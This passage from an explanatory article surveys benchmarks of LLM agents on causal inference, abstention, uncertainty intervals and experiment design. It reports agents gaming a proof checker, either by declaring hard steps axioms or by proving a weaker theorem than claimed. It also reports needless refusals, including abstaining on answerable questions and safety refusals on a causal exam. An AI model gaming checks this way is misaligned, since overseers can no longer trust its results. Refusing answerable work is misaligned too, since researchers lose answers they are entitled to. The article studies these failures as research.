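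Models did just as well on the new simulations as on the textbook examples, so the gap can't be explained by textbook examples they may have seen in training. Acharya and colleagues attribute it to the real data, which have more variables, need more cleaning and come from more complicated designs. Elaborate prompting didn't help GPT-5-mini on these studies. It scored 61 with a direct question and 50 to 54 with prompts that made it reason step by step, write a program or alternate between reasoning and using tools.

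The next table shows how four OpenAI models performed on the published studies. The method column gives an F1 score out of 100, and the other columns give the percentage of variables the model chose correctly.

| Model | Method | Treatment | Outcome | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18 | 84 | 93 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 78 | 95 | 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54 | 79 | 95 | 55 |
| o3 | 65 | 83 | 95 | 52 |

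The stronger models were much better at choosing a method but hardly better at choosing controls. A model can recognise a design partly by matching the description to a familiar type of study, whereas the right controls depend on what causes what in the particular case. The models, especially the smaller ones, often defaulted to ordinary regression, so many of them probably made the mistake described above for Card's study. *Causal AI Scientist*, which uses a decision tree and diagnostic checks, had the best average across model families on this benchmark, though some individual models did better with other prompts.

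### What a score of 38% means

Sawarni and colleagues took 120 of the questions in CausalReasoningBenchmark from political-science papers and 54 from textbooks. GPT-5.3 named the right design in 81% of cases but specified it fully in only 38%. Its estimates had a median error of 13.5% against the reference.

| Design | Questions | Right design | Fully correct | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
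| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Adjustment for measured confounders | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |
| Randomised trial | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The model often got the design right and the estimate wrong, or the reverse. On adjustment questions, it usually named the wrong design and still got close to the reference number. It usually named the right design on instrumental-variable questions, but half of its estimates for them were off by 50% or more.

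Regression discontinuity has the lowest score for a full specification, mostly because of a label. In 28 of the 44 questions, the model called the target a "local average treatment effect", but the correct label in the answer key was "conditional average treatment effect", meaning the effect at the cutoff. Many economists use "local" for this effect, and the formula is the same under either name. A reader could take the model's label to mean the effect among people who respond to an instrument, but the number wouldn't change. Accepting those 28 answers would raise the full score from 38% to 54% if they had no other faults, but some did, so the true figure is lower.

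Another 24 errors come from one dataset, on home visits to infants and their later cognitive scores. The model labelled the study a randomised trial, but the answer key requires adjustment for 25 covariates. The original study, the Infant Health and Development Program, was a randomised trial run in the United States in the 1980s. The statistician Jennifer Hill later turned it into a test for causal methods by removing the treated children of non-white mothers, which made the treated and control groups differ, and by simulating the outcomes. So the model's label fits the original trial but not the 25-covariate version that researchers use as a test.

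Sawarni and colleagues think that the word "assignment" in the questions misled the model. The model may also have recognised the trial from its training data. Either way, the 24 errors are nearly all one repeated mistake, and without it the model would have named the right design in 95% of all questions. The mistake seems to have done limited damage to the estimates. In at least 20 of the 40 adjustment questions, the estimate was off by about 4% or less, although the model named the right design in only 16. But an analyst who believed the label would see no need to adjust, and in a dataset with stronger confounding, failing to adjust could reverse the result, as it did in the hospital example.

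Missing controls are the more worrying errors. The model left out required controls in 42 questions, and more than half of these were outside the adjustment group, mainly in difference-in-differences and instrumental-variable studies. In two questions about gender quotas in parliaments and public-health spending, it used no controls, while the reference includes five earlier characteristics of each country. Without these controls, the parallel-trends assumption fails if countries that differed in these characteristics were already on different spending paths. The model also picked the wrong treatment variable in 22 questions, and in 10 it included controls that the treatment may have affected.

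In 36 of the 174 questions, the model's estimate and the reference would have led a reader to different conclusions about whether the effect was distinguishable from zero. Their confidence intervals didn't overlap in 19 questions, and they showed clear effects in opposite directions in only two. Some of these disagreements may be legitimate, since each question has a single reference answer and competent analysts choose different controls or bandwidths. Still, one in five is too many to use the estimates unchecked. The strict score understates how well the model did, while the share of estimates inside the reference interval, 83%, overstates it, particularly for instrumental variables, where the intervals are often as wide as Card's.

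### Programs that run and give the wrong answer

A correct design can still produce a wrong estimate if the code is wrong. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) had seven models write programs to estimate effects in 100 simulated datasets. Of the 700 programs, 426 ran. Of those, 66 (15.5%) failed the check, 40 because their estimate was more than 50% away from the reference and 26 because they gave no usable estimate. The 50% margin is wide enough that the ordinary-regression answer to Card's question would pass. With a 10% margin, the failure rate rises to 27.2%. The rate also depends on other scoring choices, which the researchers changed after collecting most of the outputs. Earlier versions of the scoring gave failure rates of 56% and 33%.

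A repair loop like the one in MR-MAS would miss these failures because the programs didn't crash. Comparing models may not reveal them either. In one regression-discontinuity task, models from two companies returned the same estimate, 5.075, when the reference value was 1.428. Both had run a standard package on only part of the range of data it needed.

Zhang and colleagues matched 23 published papers with simulated datasets of the same structure to test design separately from execution. Nine models had to commit to a design before seeing any data, so they could not choose one for its result. They then wrote code to carry it out, and recovered both the effect and its standard error in 15.0% of cases. This rose to 51.5% when the researchers replaced the models' designs with the reference design and told the models which conventions to follow, such as the form of the standard error.

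Better designs would fix a large share of the failures, but about half would remain. The absolute numbers are a poor guide to what a good agent can do, because each model had one attempt and could not repair a crash. Every program from GPT-4o failed to run. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude built the reference designs, which may have biased the results. Without the two Claude models, the rise was from 9.3% to 39.4%. But on the last two of six papers added later, only the Claude models improved.

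### Designing a study before the data exist

In all these tests, somebody had already collected the data, and the available columns gave strong hints about the design. A researcher planning a study doesn't have those hints. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 744 published studies of policies such as tax cuts and student loans. A model receives the policy, its setting and the aim of the research, and has to propose a design, the variables, the comparison group and the assumptions. The main test uses 74 papers from 2025, to reduce the chance that the papers were in the models' training data.

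GPT-5.1 was the best model without extra scaffolding, scoring 0.578 out of 1 overall and 49.3% for the type of design. Of the 74 papers, 42 used difference-in-differences, so a program that always gave that answer would match 57% of them. None of the twelve models reached 57% without scaffolding. The comparison is rough, because the scoring allows partial credit and a different design from the published one may be just as good. It still suggests that these models got little useful information about the design from the description of the policy.

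Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a scaffold in which separate agents propose a theory, choose a method, look for measurable variables, invent a dataset, analyse it and criticise the result. It raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665. Much of the gain came from naming the outcome correctly, where the score rose from 0.66 to 0.97. The design score rose only from 49% to 52%. Other models improved more on design. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 48% to 65%.

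The agent builds the effect into the invented dataset, so a successful analysis shows that the code can run on such data, not that the parallel-trends assumption would hold in the real world. The researchers also suspect that the need for working code pushes the agents towards simple designs with fewer controls.

### Newer models

The models in these tests are several months to two years old. Leban and colleagues tested newer ones on CausalDS, which pairs simulated data with a written story about how the variables affect one another. On 100 tasks modelled on real datasets, the median error in numerical answers, scaled to make different tasks comparable, was 0.223 for GPT-5.5 and 0.084 for GPT-6 Astra. It was 0.186 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.103 for Claude Fable 5.1. I expect newer models to do better on published studies too, but the CausalDS results can't confirm this because the stories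 supply much of the causal knowledge that GPT-5.3 lacked when it left out controls.

All twelve models in that study could extract the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was claiming that the graph identified an effect when it didn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. The tasks concerned the average effect over the whole population, but an instrument on its own gives the effect only for the people it influences, as in Card's study. The correct response was therefore to give no estimate.

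## Recognising when the data cannot answer the question

In some studies, no analysis of the available data can correctly estimate the causal effect a researcher is interested in. Nothing in the data reveals this, because a regression will still run and can have a small standard error. An agent has to work out from the causal assumptions alone that it should abstain, or decline to estimate the effect.

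### Two models, one table

Suppose half of a large group of people take a supplement (X=1). A month later, 70% of those who took it feel better (Y=1), compared with 30% of those who didn't. So P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.7 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.3. At least two causal models produce exactly these numbers.

In one model, people take the supplement at random, and it raises their chance of feeling better from 0.3 to 0.7, an effect of 0.4.

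In the other, the supplement does nothing. Half of the people exercise, but nobody recorded who does. Of those who exercise, 90% take the supplement and 75% feel better. Of those who don't, 10% take it and 25% feel better. Nine in ten supplement users therefore exercise, and the share of users who feel better is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. For non-users it is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30. The supplement's effect is zero, because 50% would feel better whether everyone took it or no one did.

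Even a million records would show a difference of about 0.4 between users and non-users under either model, so collecting more records can't distinguish the two models.

The table does rule out some effects. If everyone took the supplement, the 35% of people who took it and felt better would still feel better, but the table doesn't show how the half who didn't take it would have felt with it. The share who feel better would therefore be between 35% and 85%. If no one took it, the share would be between 15% and 65%. So the effect is between −0.30 and 0.70. These worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed, always include zero when the outcome is yes or no.

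### What the back-door criterion and the ID algorithm decide

The back-door criterion is a test for whether adjusting for a set of measured variables removes confounding. The set must contain nothing that X affects, and it must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. A set blocks a path if it includes a variable on the path that isn't a collider, or if the path has a collider and the set leaves out both the collider and everything the collider affects. In the second supplement model, no measured variable can block the path X ← exercise → Y.

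Failing the back-door criterion doesn't always mean that the effect is out of reach. Suppose the supplement works only by blocking an enzyme, M, which researchers measured, and exercise has no influence on the enzyme except through the supplement. The front-door formula then gives the effect without any data on exercise:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The formula multiplies two effects that the data identify. Suppose the supplement raises the share of people with a blocked enzyme from 20% to 70%, and a blocked enzyme raises the chance of feeling better by 0.4 among both users and non-users. The effect of the supplement is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. These figures are compatible with the original table, where the difference was also 0.4, so half of that difference would be causal and half would come from exercise.

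The ID algorithm covers both cases and many others. It takes a graph that marks where hidden common causes may act, and a question such as P(y | do(x)). It either returns a formula that uses only observable probabilities or reports that no such formula exists. It groups the variables that are connected by hidden common causes and tries to compute each group's contribution separately. For a single treatment, this always works if no chain of hidden common causes connects the treatment to any of its direct effects. Exercise connects the supplement to feeling better, so the algorithm fails if feeling better is a direct effect of the supplement, but succeeds if the only direct effect is the enzyme. Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl showed that the algorithm is complete, meaning that whenever it finds no formula, there are two models, like those for the supplement, that fit the graph and the data but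 give different values for the effect.

### Early tests, and traps that the data can expose

Zhijing Jin and colleagues published two early tests of such reasoning in 2023. In Corr2Cause, a model is given a list of which variables are correlated and must judge whether a causal claim follows. Models of the time did little better than guessing. CLadder has questions at all three of Pearl's levels, but as Leban and colleagues point out, the questions supply the necessary probabilities and always have an answer, so a model never needs to estimate anything or abstain. Some newer tests include unanswerable questions. In CauGym, for example, the correct reply to some questions is that a necessary condition is missing.

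*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect statistical traps in raw data, such as a confounder that reverses an effect or a sample selected on a collider. Its benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 simulated datasets of more than 500 rows each. Each question comes in five versions, from one that names the confounder and the paradox to one that only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. Models either answered directly from the data or wrote a program and interpreted its output. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades differed from three statisticians' by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

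| Model | Direct, all questions | With code, all questions | Direct, no hints | With code, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41 | 43 | 18 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32 | 36 | 16 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 37 | 8 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24 | 32 | 8 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Code helped most of the stronger models and hurt some small ones, whose programs often failed. One attempt at debugging brought the small models back to about the scores they got by answering directly. The largest gains came on confounding, where GPT-4.1 went from 17 to 47, presumably because a program can compare subgroups that are hard to tally without one. But o4-mini did worse with code on mediation and on inferring causal structure. Even with code, every model in the table scored much lower when it had no hints, so being able to run an analysis helps little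 if the model hasn't worked out which analysis it needs.

Without code, the models could also ignore the data. Du and colleagues gave three models records of a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged "HealthPlus" beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, whatever the records showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial every time.

These models are now old. The benchmark also leaves hidden confounders to future work, so a better analysis could in principle avoid its traps, whereas no analysis could distinguish between the two supplement models.

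### Twelve agents and the temptation of an instrument

CausalDS, whose stories and simulated data come from hidden causal models, tests whether agents recognise when the data cannot answer a question. In its October 2026 version, software applies identification methods to the true graph to determine whether each effect is identifiable. If it isn't, the only correct answer is to abstain. Twelve agents took two exams three times each: a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks, with a mix of questions modelled on published studies, and a "hard" exam of 200 tasks.

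The agents drew the graph from the story perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts, but wrongly claimed 796 times that an effect was identifiable. More than nine in ten of these claims involved an instrument or something that looked like one.

In one task, a subsidy influences who gets a treatment, and a hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. As in Card's study, the instrument (here, the subsidy) gives the effect only for the people it influences, not the average over everyone. Kimi K2.6 worked this out, then decided that the question probably came from a course that expected a simpler answer. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that the effects were linear and additive, which would have solved the problem, but the story didn't support this assumption and the task included no data to check it. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake at first, but corrected itself after noticing that the treatment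 in the story worked by a threshold.

An economist would usually report that narrower effect and label it as such. The benchmark does not allow that answer or bounds. Its marking is strict, but an unlabelled number would mislead a reader who wanted the average effect over everyone.

The next table shows how often eight of the agents abstained when they should have, and how often they declined questions that had an answer. The shares are totals across the kinds of question Leban and colleagues report.

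| Agent | Abstained correctly, realistic exam (16 targets) | Abstained correctly, hard exam (56 targets) | Needless abstentions per run, hard exam (144 targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 100% | under 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 88% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 65% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 50% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 85% | under 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50% | 90% | 5 |
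| GLM 5.3 | 46% | 76% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 51% | 2 |

On the realistic exam, several strong agents abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable targets, although GPT-6 Astra abstained on almost all of them. There are 16 such targets, so each is worth about six points and small differences in score mean little. The higher scores on the hard exam come partly from 13 targets with a hidden common cause and no instrument, where nearly all the agents abstained.

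The needless abstentions happened mostly in front-door problems like the one with the enzyme, where the agent saw a hidden common cause and declined to answer. A high abstention rate is therefore not enough, because an agent that declined whenever a story mentioned something unmeasured would get a perfect score in the first two columns. GPT-5.5 tended towards this behaviour.

An agent's decision to abstain can also depend on chance or wording. The realistic exam had five unanswerable questions that asked directly about identification. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got four right at least once in three runs, but none right every time. In a separate test, Leban and colleagues presented the same graph and numbers with four different stories. For one front-door problem, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 both abstained on the same two stories and attempted an estimate on the other two. Asking a question again in new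 words is therefore an easy check, although an agent can repeat the same mistake. In 61% of the wrong verdicts from eight leading agents, the error was already there when the agent first named a method or judged whether the effect was identifiable.

### Intervals that are too narrow

When an effect is identifiable, the agent still has to report how uncertain its estimate is. Leban and colleagues collected 2,231 intervals that the agents had reported as 95% intervals, and only 39% contained the true value. The figure was 79% when the records contained every variable directly, and 29% when they contained only very noisy measurements of many variables.

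Nearly three quarters of the intervals that missed were centred fairly close to the true value but were too narrow. The typical one would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide. A likely reason is how the agents computed them. In almost all the failures the researchers examined, the agent used a standard formula or a bootstrap, which re-estimates the effect on many random resamples of the rows. Both methods measure how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, but unless the analyst takes extra steps, they leave out the error from reconstructing a variable from noisy measurements and from choosing one statistical model over another.

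Suppose sampling gives an estimate a standard error of 0.02 and the reconstruction adds an independent error of 0.05. The correct 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(0.02² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.106 on each side. An agent that counts only the sampling error will report an interval that extends 0.039 on each side, which is 2.7 times too narrow and contains the true value about half the time.

Some of these central estimates were also inaccurate. The study counts an estimate as close if its error is at most 0.25 × (1 + |true effect|), which is generous for small effects. In one front-door task, the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, with an interval from about −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". This counts as a good estimate with a narrow interval, but a reader would have concluded that there was no effect. All eight leading agents missed the true value in every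 run of this task. Measurement noise had weakened the apparent link between the intermediate variable and the outcome. The noise weakens the link in every resample too, so a bootstrap can't reveal the problem, and more rows of the same quality wouldn't fix it.

These intervals are why GPT-6 Astra came first on the realistic exam but fourth on the hard one. It answered 96% of the pass-or-fail questions correctly on the realistic exam and 90% on the hard exam, the best result on both. But 143 of the 167 hard tasks that used data had heavy measurement noise, and the overall score severely penalises intervals that miss the true value. The penalty for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses. For the task above, the penalty for Fable's interval is 0.061 + 40 × 0.073 ≈ 3.0, while the penalty for an interval from −0.15 to 0.11 would have been 0.26.

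GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, won the hard exam with better intervals, although it got only 73% of the pass-or-fail questions right. It also used about 60 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as Astra, which typically wrote one script and submitted the result. Astra is clearly the better choice for a researcher who needs to know whether a dataset can answer a question at all, but its error margins need a separate check. Claude Fable 5.1's position is harder to compare across the two exams, partly because it lost points for safety refusals on the realistic one.

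### Leaving the verdict to an algorithm

The agents read the graph correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so an obvious fix is to pass the graph to a program that runs the ID algorithm. The benchmark uses two such programs, y0 and DoWhy, for its answer key. On these tasks, using one should eliminate most false claims of identifiability and most needless abstentions.

A real dataset doesn't come with a list of every relevant cause. If a model draws the supplement graph without exercise, the algorithm correctly returns P(y | x) as the formula for that graph, and the effect comes out as 0.4. If the model adds a hidden common cause, the algorithm correctly finds that no formula exists. A model that cautiously draws a hidden cause behind every pair of variables will never get a formula for any effect. The hard question is still whether something like exercise affects both variables,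 and models' knowledge of causes is least reliable in new research. Running the algorithm on several plausible graphs and listing the omissions that change the result would help, because an expert could then check those first.

The algorithm also uses only the assumptions that a graph can express. A graph cannot express parallel trends or the assumption that a subsidy never discourages anyone from taking a treatment. Used alone, the algorithm would reject Card's study of schooling and many other studies that rely on an instrument or a comparison of trends. An agent needs a way to state such assumptions and to name the narrower effect they identify.

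Checking proofs by computer can make the rules themselves more trustworthy. *Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a Lean library of 8,179 definitions and theorems about causal inference. Lean is a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The library includes the back-door and front-door results, theorems for instruments and difference-in-differences, and a proof that any formula the ID algorithm returns is correct.

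Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one its author meant to prove. In one of Tan and Syrgkanis's runs, an agent declared the difficult steps axioms, and Lean accepted the result. In another, an agent changed an assumption and proved a weaker theorem than the paper claimed. The researchers now use language models to compare each formal statement with the claim it is supposed to express. Checking a causal graph similarly involves comparing it with the hospital or market it describes, which requires knowing how that hospital or market works.

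## Choosing and running experiments

A new experiment can sometimes answer a question that the existing data can't. In the supplement example, deciding by coin toss who takes the supplement would show whether it works or whether exercise explains the difference. An agent that runs its own experiments has to find such a test within a limited budget.

### What an experimenter has to decide

The experimenter has to choose which variable to change, what to hold fixed, how many samples to buy and when to stop.

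Suppose each extra unit of A raises B by 2, each extra unit of B raises Y by 3, and A affects Y only through B. If the experimenter raises A by 1 and doesn't intervene on anything else, B rises by 2 and Y rises by 2 × 3 = 6, which is A's total effect on Y. To learn that A has no direct effect on Y, the experimenter has to raise A by 1 while holding B at its old value, and see that Y doesn't move.

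If all effects are linear, the total effect of A on Y is the sum of the effects along each route from A to Y, and the effect along a route is the product of the effects of its steps. If A also lowered Y directly by 6 per unit, the total would be 6 − 6 = 0, and A would appear not to matter in an experiment that changed only A.

The right experiment depends on the question. A grower deciding whether to turn up A wants the total effect, and holding B fixed would hide it, just as adjusting for the mediator hid the harm in the hospital example. A scientist who wants to know how the system works, or whether A will still matter once somebody controls B, needs the direct effect.

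Now suppose there are two rival explanations. In the first, A affects Y only through B, as above. In the second, A raises Y directly by 6 and B has no effect. Both predict that Y rises by 6 when we change A without holding B fixed, so no number of samples from that experiment can separate them. If we change A and hold B fixed, the first predicts no change in Y and the second predicts a rise of 6. Expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment's result would reduce our uncertainty about which explanation is true. If the two explanations start out equally likely and there is little noise, the expected gain is 0 bits for the first experiment and almost 1 bit, the most possible, for the second. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that picks its experiments this way.

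For an experiment with two groups, a standard formula gives the number of samples needed in each:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome within a group and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ at the usual 5% significance level. If the noise in Y has a variance of 4 and δ is 1, each group needs 64 samples. If B is free to vary and its own noise has a variance of 1, it adds 3² × 1 = 9 to the variance of Y, for a total of 13, and each group needs 16 × 13 = 208 samples. Holding B fixed therefore also reduces the number of samples needed to detect a difference of the same size.

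Agents often stop too early. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents experimented on a simulated crystal and then predicted the frequency of another crystal that obeyed the same equations. Successful and failed runs alike left about half of the allowed experiments unused. The failed runs mostly ended with equations that didn't fit the measurements the agent had already made. Requiring agents to check their equations against those measurements before answering raised accuracy on the four-variable tasks from 48% to 60%. The models were from the GPT-5 generation, so newer ones may stop early less often, but the check takes almost no extra work.

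### Thirteen models with a budget

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 6,727 simulated investigations. The agent gets a list of variables named with random strings and has to find the direct causes of an outcome and the size of their direct effects. It can buy rows of observational data or, at a higher price per row, run an experiment. An experiment fixes the agent's chosen variables at one set of values in one random group and at another set in a second group. The default budget is five times the estimated cost of a competent investigation. In 3,802 of the investigations, all effects were linear. In the other 2,925, the effects on the outcome were curved, and the agent also had to work out their shape.

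For each variable that an agent got wrong, the researchers looked for the step where the investigation failed. The table covers 3,643 errors from the linear tasks.

| State of the evidence on the variable | Counting experiments only | Also crediting observational data |
|---|---|---|
| Never tested | 62.3% | 19.2% |
| Tested without holding the others fixed | 20.5% | 1.0% |
| Tested properly, but with too few samples | 11.2% | 11.2% |
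| Enough evidence, but no correct answer from it | 2.4% | 65.0% |
| Still unresolved for other reasons | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The top three rows are failures of experimental design. If only experiments count as evidence of causation, these failures make up 94% of the errors on the linear tasks and 84.5% on the tasks with curved effects. But the linear tasks had no hidden variables, so an agent could also have found the direct causes by regression on observational data. A simple script that did this got every direct cause right in 98.7% of trials, with a fifth of the default budget. When Liu and colleagues ran such a regression on the rows each agent had already collected, it corrected most of the agent's errors. If regression also counts, experimental design accounts for 31% of the errors on the linear tasks, and the main failure is not using the data.

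The 94% figure is poor evidence that current agents with ordinary software can't design experiments. In the basic setup, an agent could only observe, experiment, check its budget and submit an answer. It couldn't run code, so it would have had to do the regression in its own text. Also, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 of the 3,091 errors in the study's breakdown by model.

A test with ready-made data gives more direct evidence about Claude Sonnet 4.6. When researchers gave it data from controlled experiments, which change one variable and hold the others fixed, it found exactly the right direct causes in 14 of 15 tasks. When the experiments let the other variables respond, so that the data showed total effects, it succeeded in 9 of 15, although it could have obtained better data. In another test, it received the true causal graph and only had to measure the effects, but it ran no controlled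 experiments in any of the 15 tasks. Although the samples are small, they suggest that the model can use controlled experiments but tends not to run them itself.

Of six models that worked on the same 15 tasks, two ran about ten controlled experiments per task and the other four ran at most one. A model's size and price were poor predictors of its performance. Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash found all the direct causes in 93% of these tasks. On a harder set, it found them all in 91% of tasks, compared with 36% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

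### What improved the experiments

Liu and colleagues tried several fixes that leave the model unchanged. The simplest was to make the budget 125 times as large, which raised the share of fully correct answers from 17% to 78% on linear tasks and from 10% to 73% on curved ones. On the linear tasks, the agents mostly used the extra money to test more variables. They ran no controlled experiments below the largest budget, and only 15% of the investigations at that budget included one.

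This worked as well as it did because many graphs had no intermediate variables, so the total and direct effects were the same. Experiments without controls account for 1% of the errors in those graphs and 44% in graphs with intermediate variables. In the example of A, B and Y, spending a larger budget on changing A alone would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 6. When effects were curved, the agents did use a larger budget to run more controlled experiments, and the median number rose from 4 to 14.

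Agents with four basic statistical tools did better on the smallest budget than agents without tools did on the largest, because they could analyse observational data, which used little of the budget. Relying on observational data works only if the agent can observe every important variable. A set of tools for checking causal graphs made no difference.

Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) found in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* that access to statistical tools often made agents leave more arrows undecided, without leading them to better experiments. The PC algorithm, with a simple rule for choosing interventions, scored 43% in recovering the arrows, compared with 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% for a random graph and 23% for GPT-5.4. The researchers treat the results mainly as a check on the benchmark's difficulty.

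Another fix was to limit how many rows an agent could buy at a time, which raised the share of fully correct answers from 21% to 64% and the share of investigations with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. The best limit was 7 rows, close to the 6.58 that the sample-size formula required. A real laboratory could set a similar limit, but it would first have to estimate the noise and the smallest important effect. The researchers could take both values from the simulation.

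The last repair was a written procedure in the prompt. The version for curved effects has five steps:

1. Take a sample of observational data.
2. Change each candidate variable while holding all the others fixed.
3. For each one that matters, try at least four values to find the shape of its effect.
4. Spend what is left where it reduces uncertainty most for its cost.
5. Stop once the direct causes and the shapes are clear.

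On the linear tasks, three models ran no controlled experiments until they were given a written procedure, and then ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per investigation. With it, they got 87%, 73% and 40% of the tasks fully right. GPT-6 Astra, which runs controlled experiments without being told to, got 100%. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the capability. Their results are more favourable to instructions than this conclusion, because two other models that ran controlled experiments unprompted got 60% and 53%, less than two of the three models that followed the procedure.

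The results for curved effects fit the researchers' conclusion better. The procedure cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical error from 0.50 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is perfect, but all eight stronger models in the comparison had errors of 0.12 or less without it.

### Repairing a system when nobody has posed the question

In Causal Discovery Bench, an agent knows that it is looking for the direct causes of one outcome. In ACED-REPAIR, the part of the ACED benchmark with the broken greenhouses and bioreactors, the agent knows only that production has fallen. It can run 15 experiments, with about 25 controls to adjust and 26 signals to measure. In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs about 12 times a day, but the best rate is about 26. This starves the plants of a nutrient and damages the leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing the cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture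 correlate with yield, but only because all three depend on when the crop was planted. Correcting the irrigation rate raises the yield by about half.

Chen and colleagues built each system around one of nine structures that mislead anyone who picks a repair based on correlations. The table gives the percentage of systems that each of three leading models repaired. The two GPT models made three attempts at each of 54 systems, and Claude Opus 5.5 made one attempt at each of 540.

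| Structure | What misleads the agent | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal that only shares a cause with the output looks like the cause | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Selection | The records leave out some units | 56 | 50 | 58 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| Instrument only | The cause is hidden and only one setting reaches it | 83 | 61 | 65 |
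| Surrogate outcome | One control raises the reported output but not the true one | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Dose window | The right control works only in a middle range | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| Synergy | Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another | 6 | 0 | 0 |

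An investigation is accepted only if the agent's repair recovers at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the agent correctly explains the cause. GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate was 43%, GPT-6.1 Sol's was 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's was 17%. Sol's rate is the average of three runs on the same systems, which had rates of 43%, 22% and 31%, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's ability.

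The models failed at different stages. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a control that acts on the true cause, separately from other controls, in 94% of the systems. But it tried a working repair in only 50%. In the rest, it was usually missing a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 tested such a control separately in only 59% of the systems, and pushed it in the helpful direction in 44%. Agents that tried a working repair nearly always recommended it.

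The agents did much better when someone else posed the question. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on the basic questions in the benchmark's companion set with at least one scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored only 62% to 94%, so this test can't be used to identify the best investigators either.

Every model failed on problems with two independent causes. Chen and colleagues found that agents rarely recommended corrections for both. Suppose one fault reduces a greenhouse's yield by 60 units and another reduces it by 40. Correcting the first recovers 60% of the loss, which looks like success, but an agent that stops there fails. To find the other fault, it has to leave the first correction in place and use its few remaining experiments to look for the cause of the missing 40 units. It can't try combinations blindly, because 25 controls make 300 pairs even before counting the possible doses.

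Synergy pairs also need two controls, yet GPT-6 Astra repaired 61% of those systems. A likely reason is that neither control does much alone, so the agent has no partial success to settle for. The hidden-subtype systems also contain a second cause. In three of them, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly which group to treat but left the other cause uncorrected.

Simple scripts also failed on every system with competing causes or a hidden subtype, but they did well elsewhere. One script ranked the settings by their correlation with the output, tested the top three in both directions and then searched for the best dose. It repaired 53% of the 540 systems, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, though it kept all its data in memory, while the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes. Showing GPT-6 Astra the whole history of the investigation raised its acceptance rate from 41%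 to 56%, but doing the same for GPT-6.1 Sol made no difference. Doubling the number of experiments raised Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate from 17% to 30%. For a laboratory that uses such an agent, providing a full record of earlier results would probably cost less than running more experiments.

### Drones that survive because they are broken

An agent can also go wrong because of which cases it sees. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 models design drones by choosing how much armour to put on each part. Each agent could fly up to 200 drones in at most ten batches before submitting one design, which the researchers tested on 1,000 drones. In most of the 14 scenarios, the agent started with records of drones that survived.

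In the antenna scenarios, storms damage the antenna, and most of the surviving drones have broken ones. The obvious response is to armour the antenna. But a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone:

P(detected) = p + 0.75 × h/50 while the antenna works, and 0.30 × p once it is destroyed

Here p is the baseline chance of detection and h is the antenna's remaining health, out of 50. If p is 0.10, the enemy detects a drone with an undamaged antenna 85% of the time and a drone with a destroyed one 3% of the time. The survivors came back partly because their antennas had broken. The best design leaves the antenna without armour, and about 82% of drones built this way survive. An agent could discover this by flying two batches that differ only in antenna armour.

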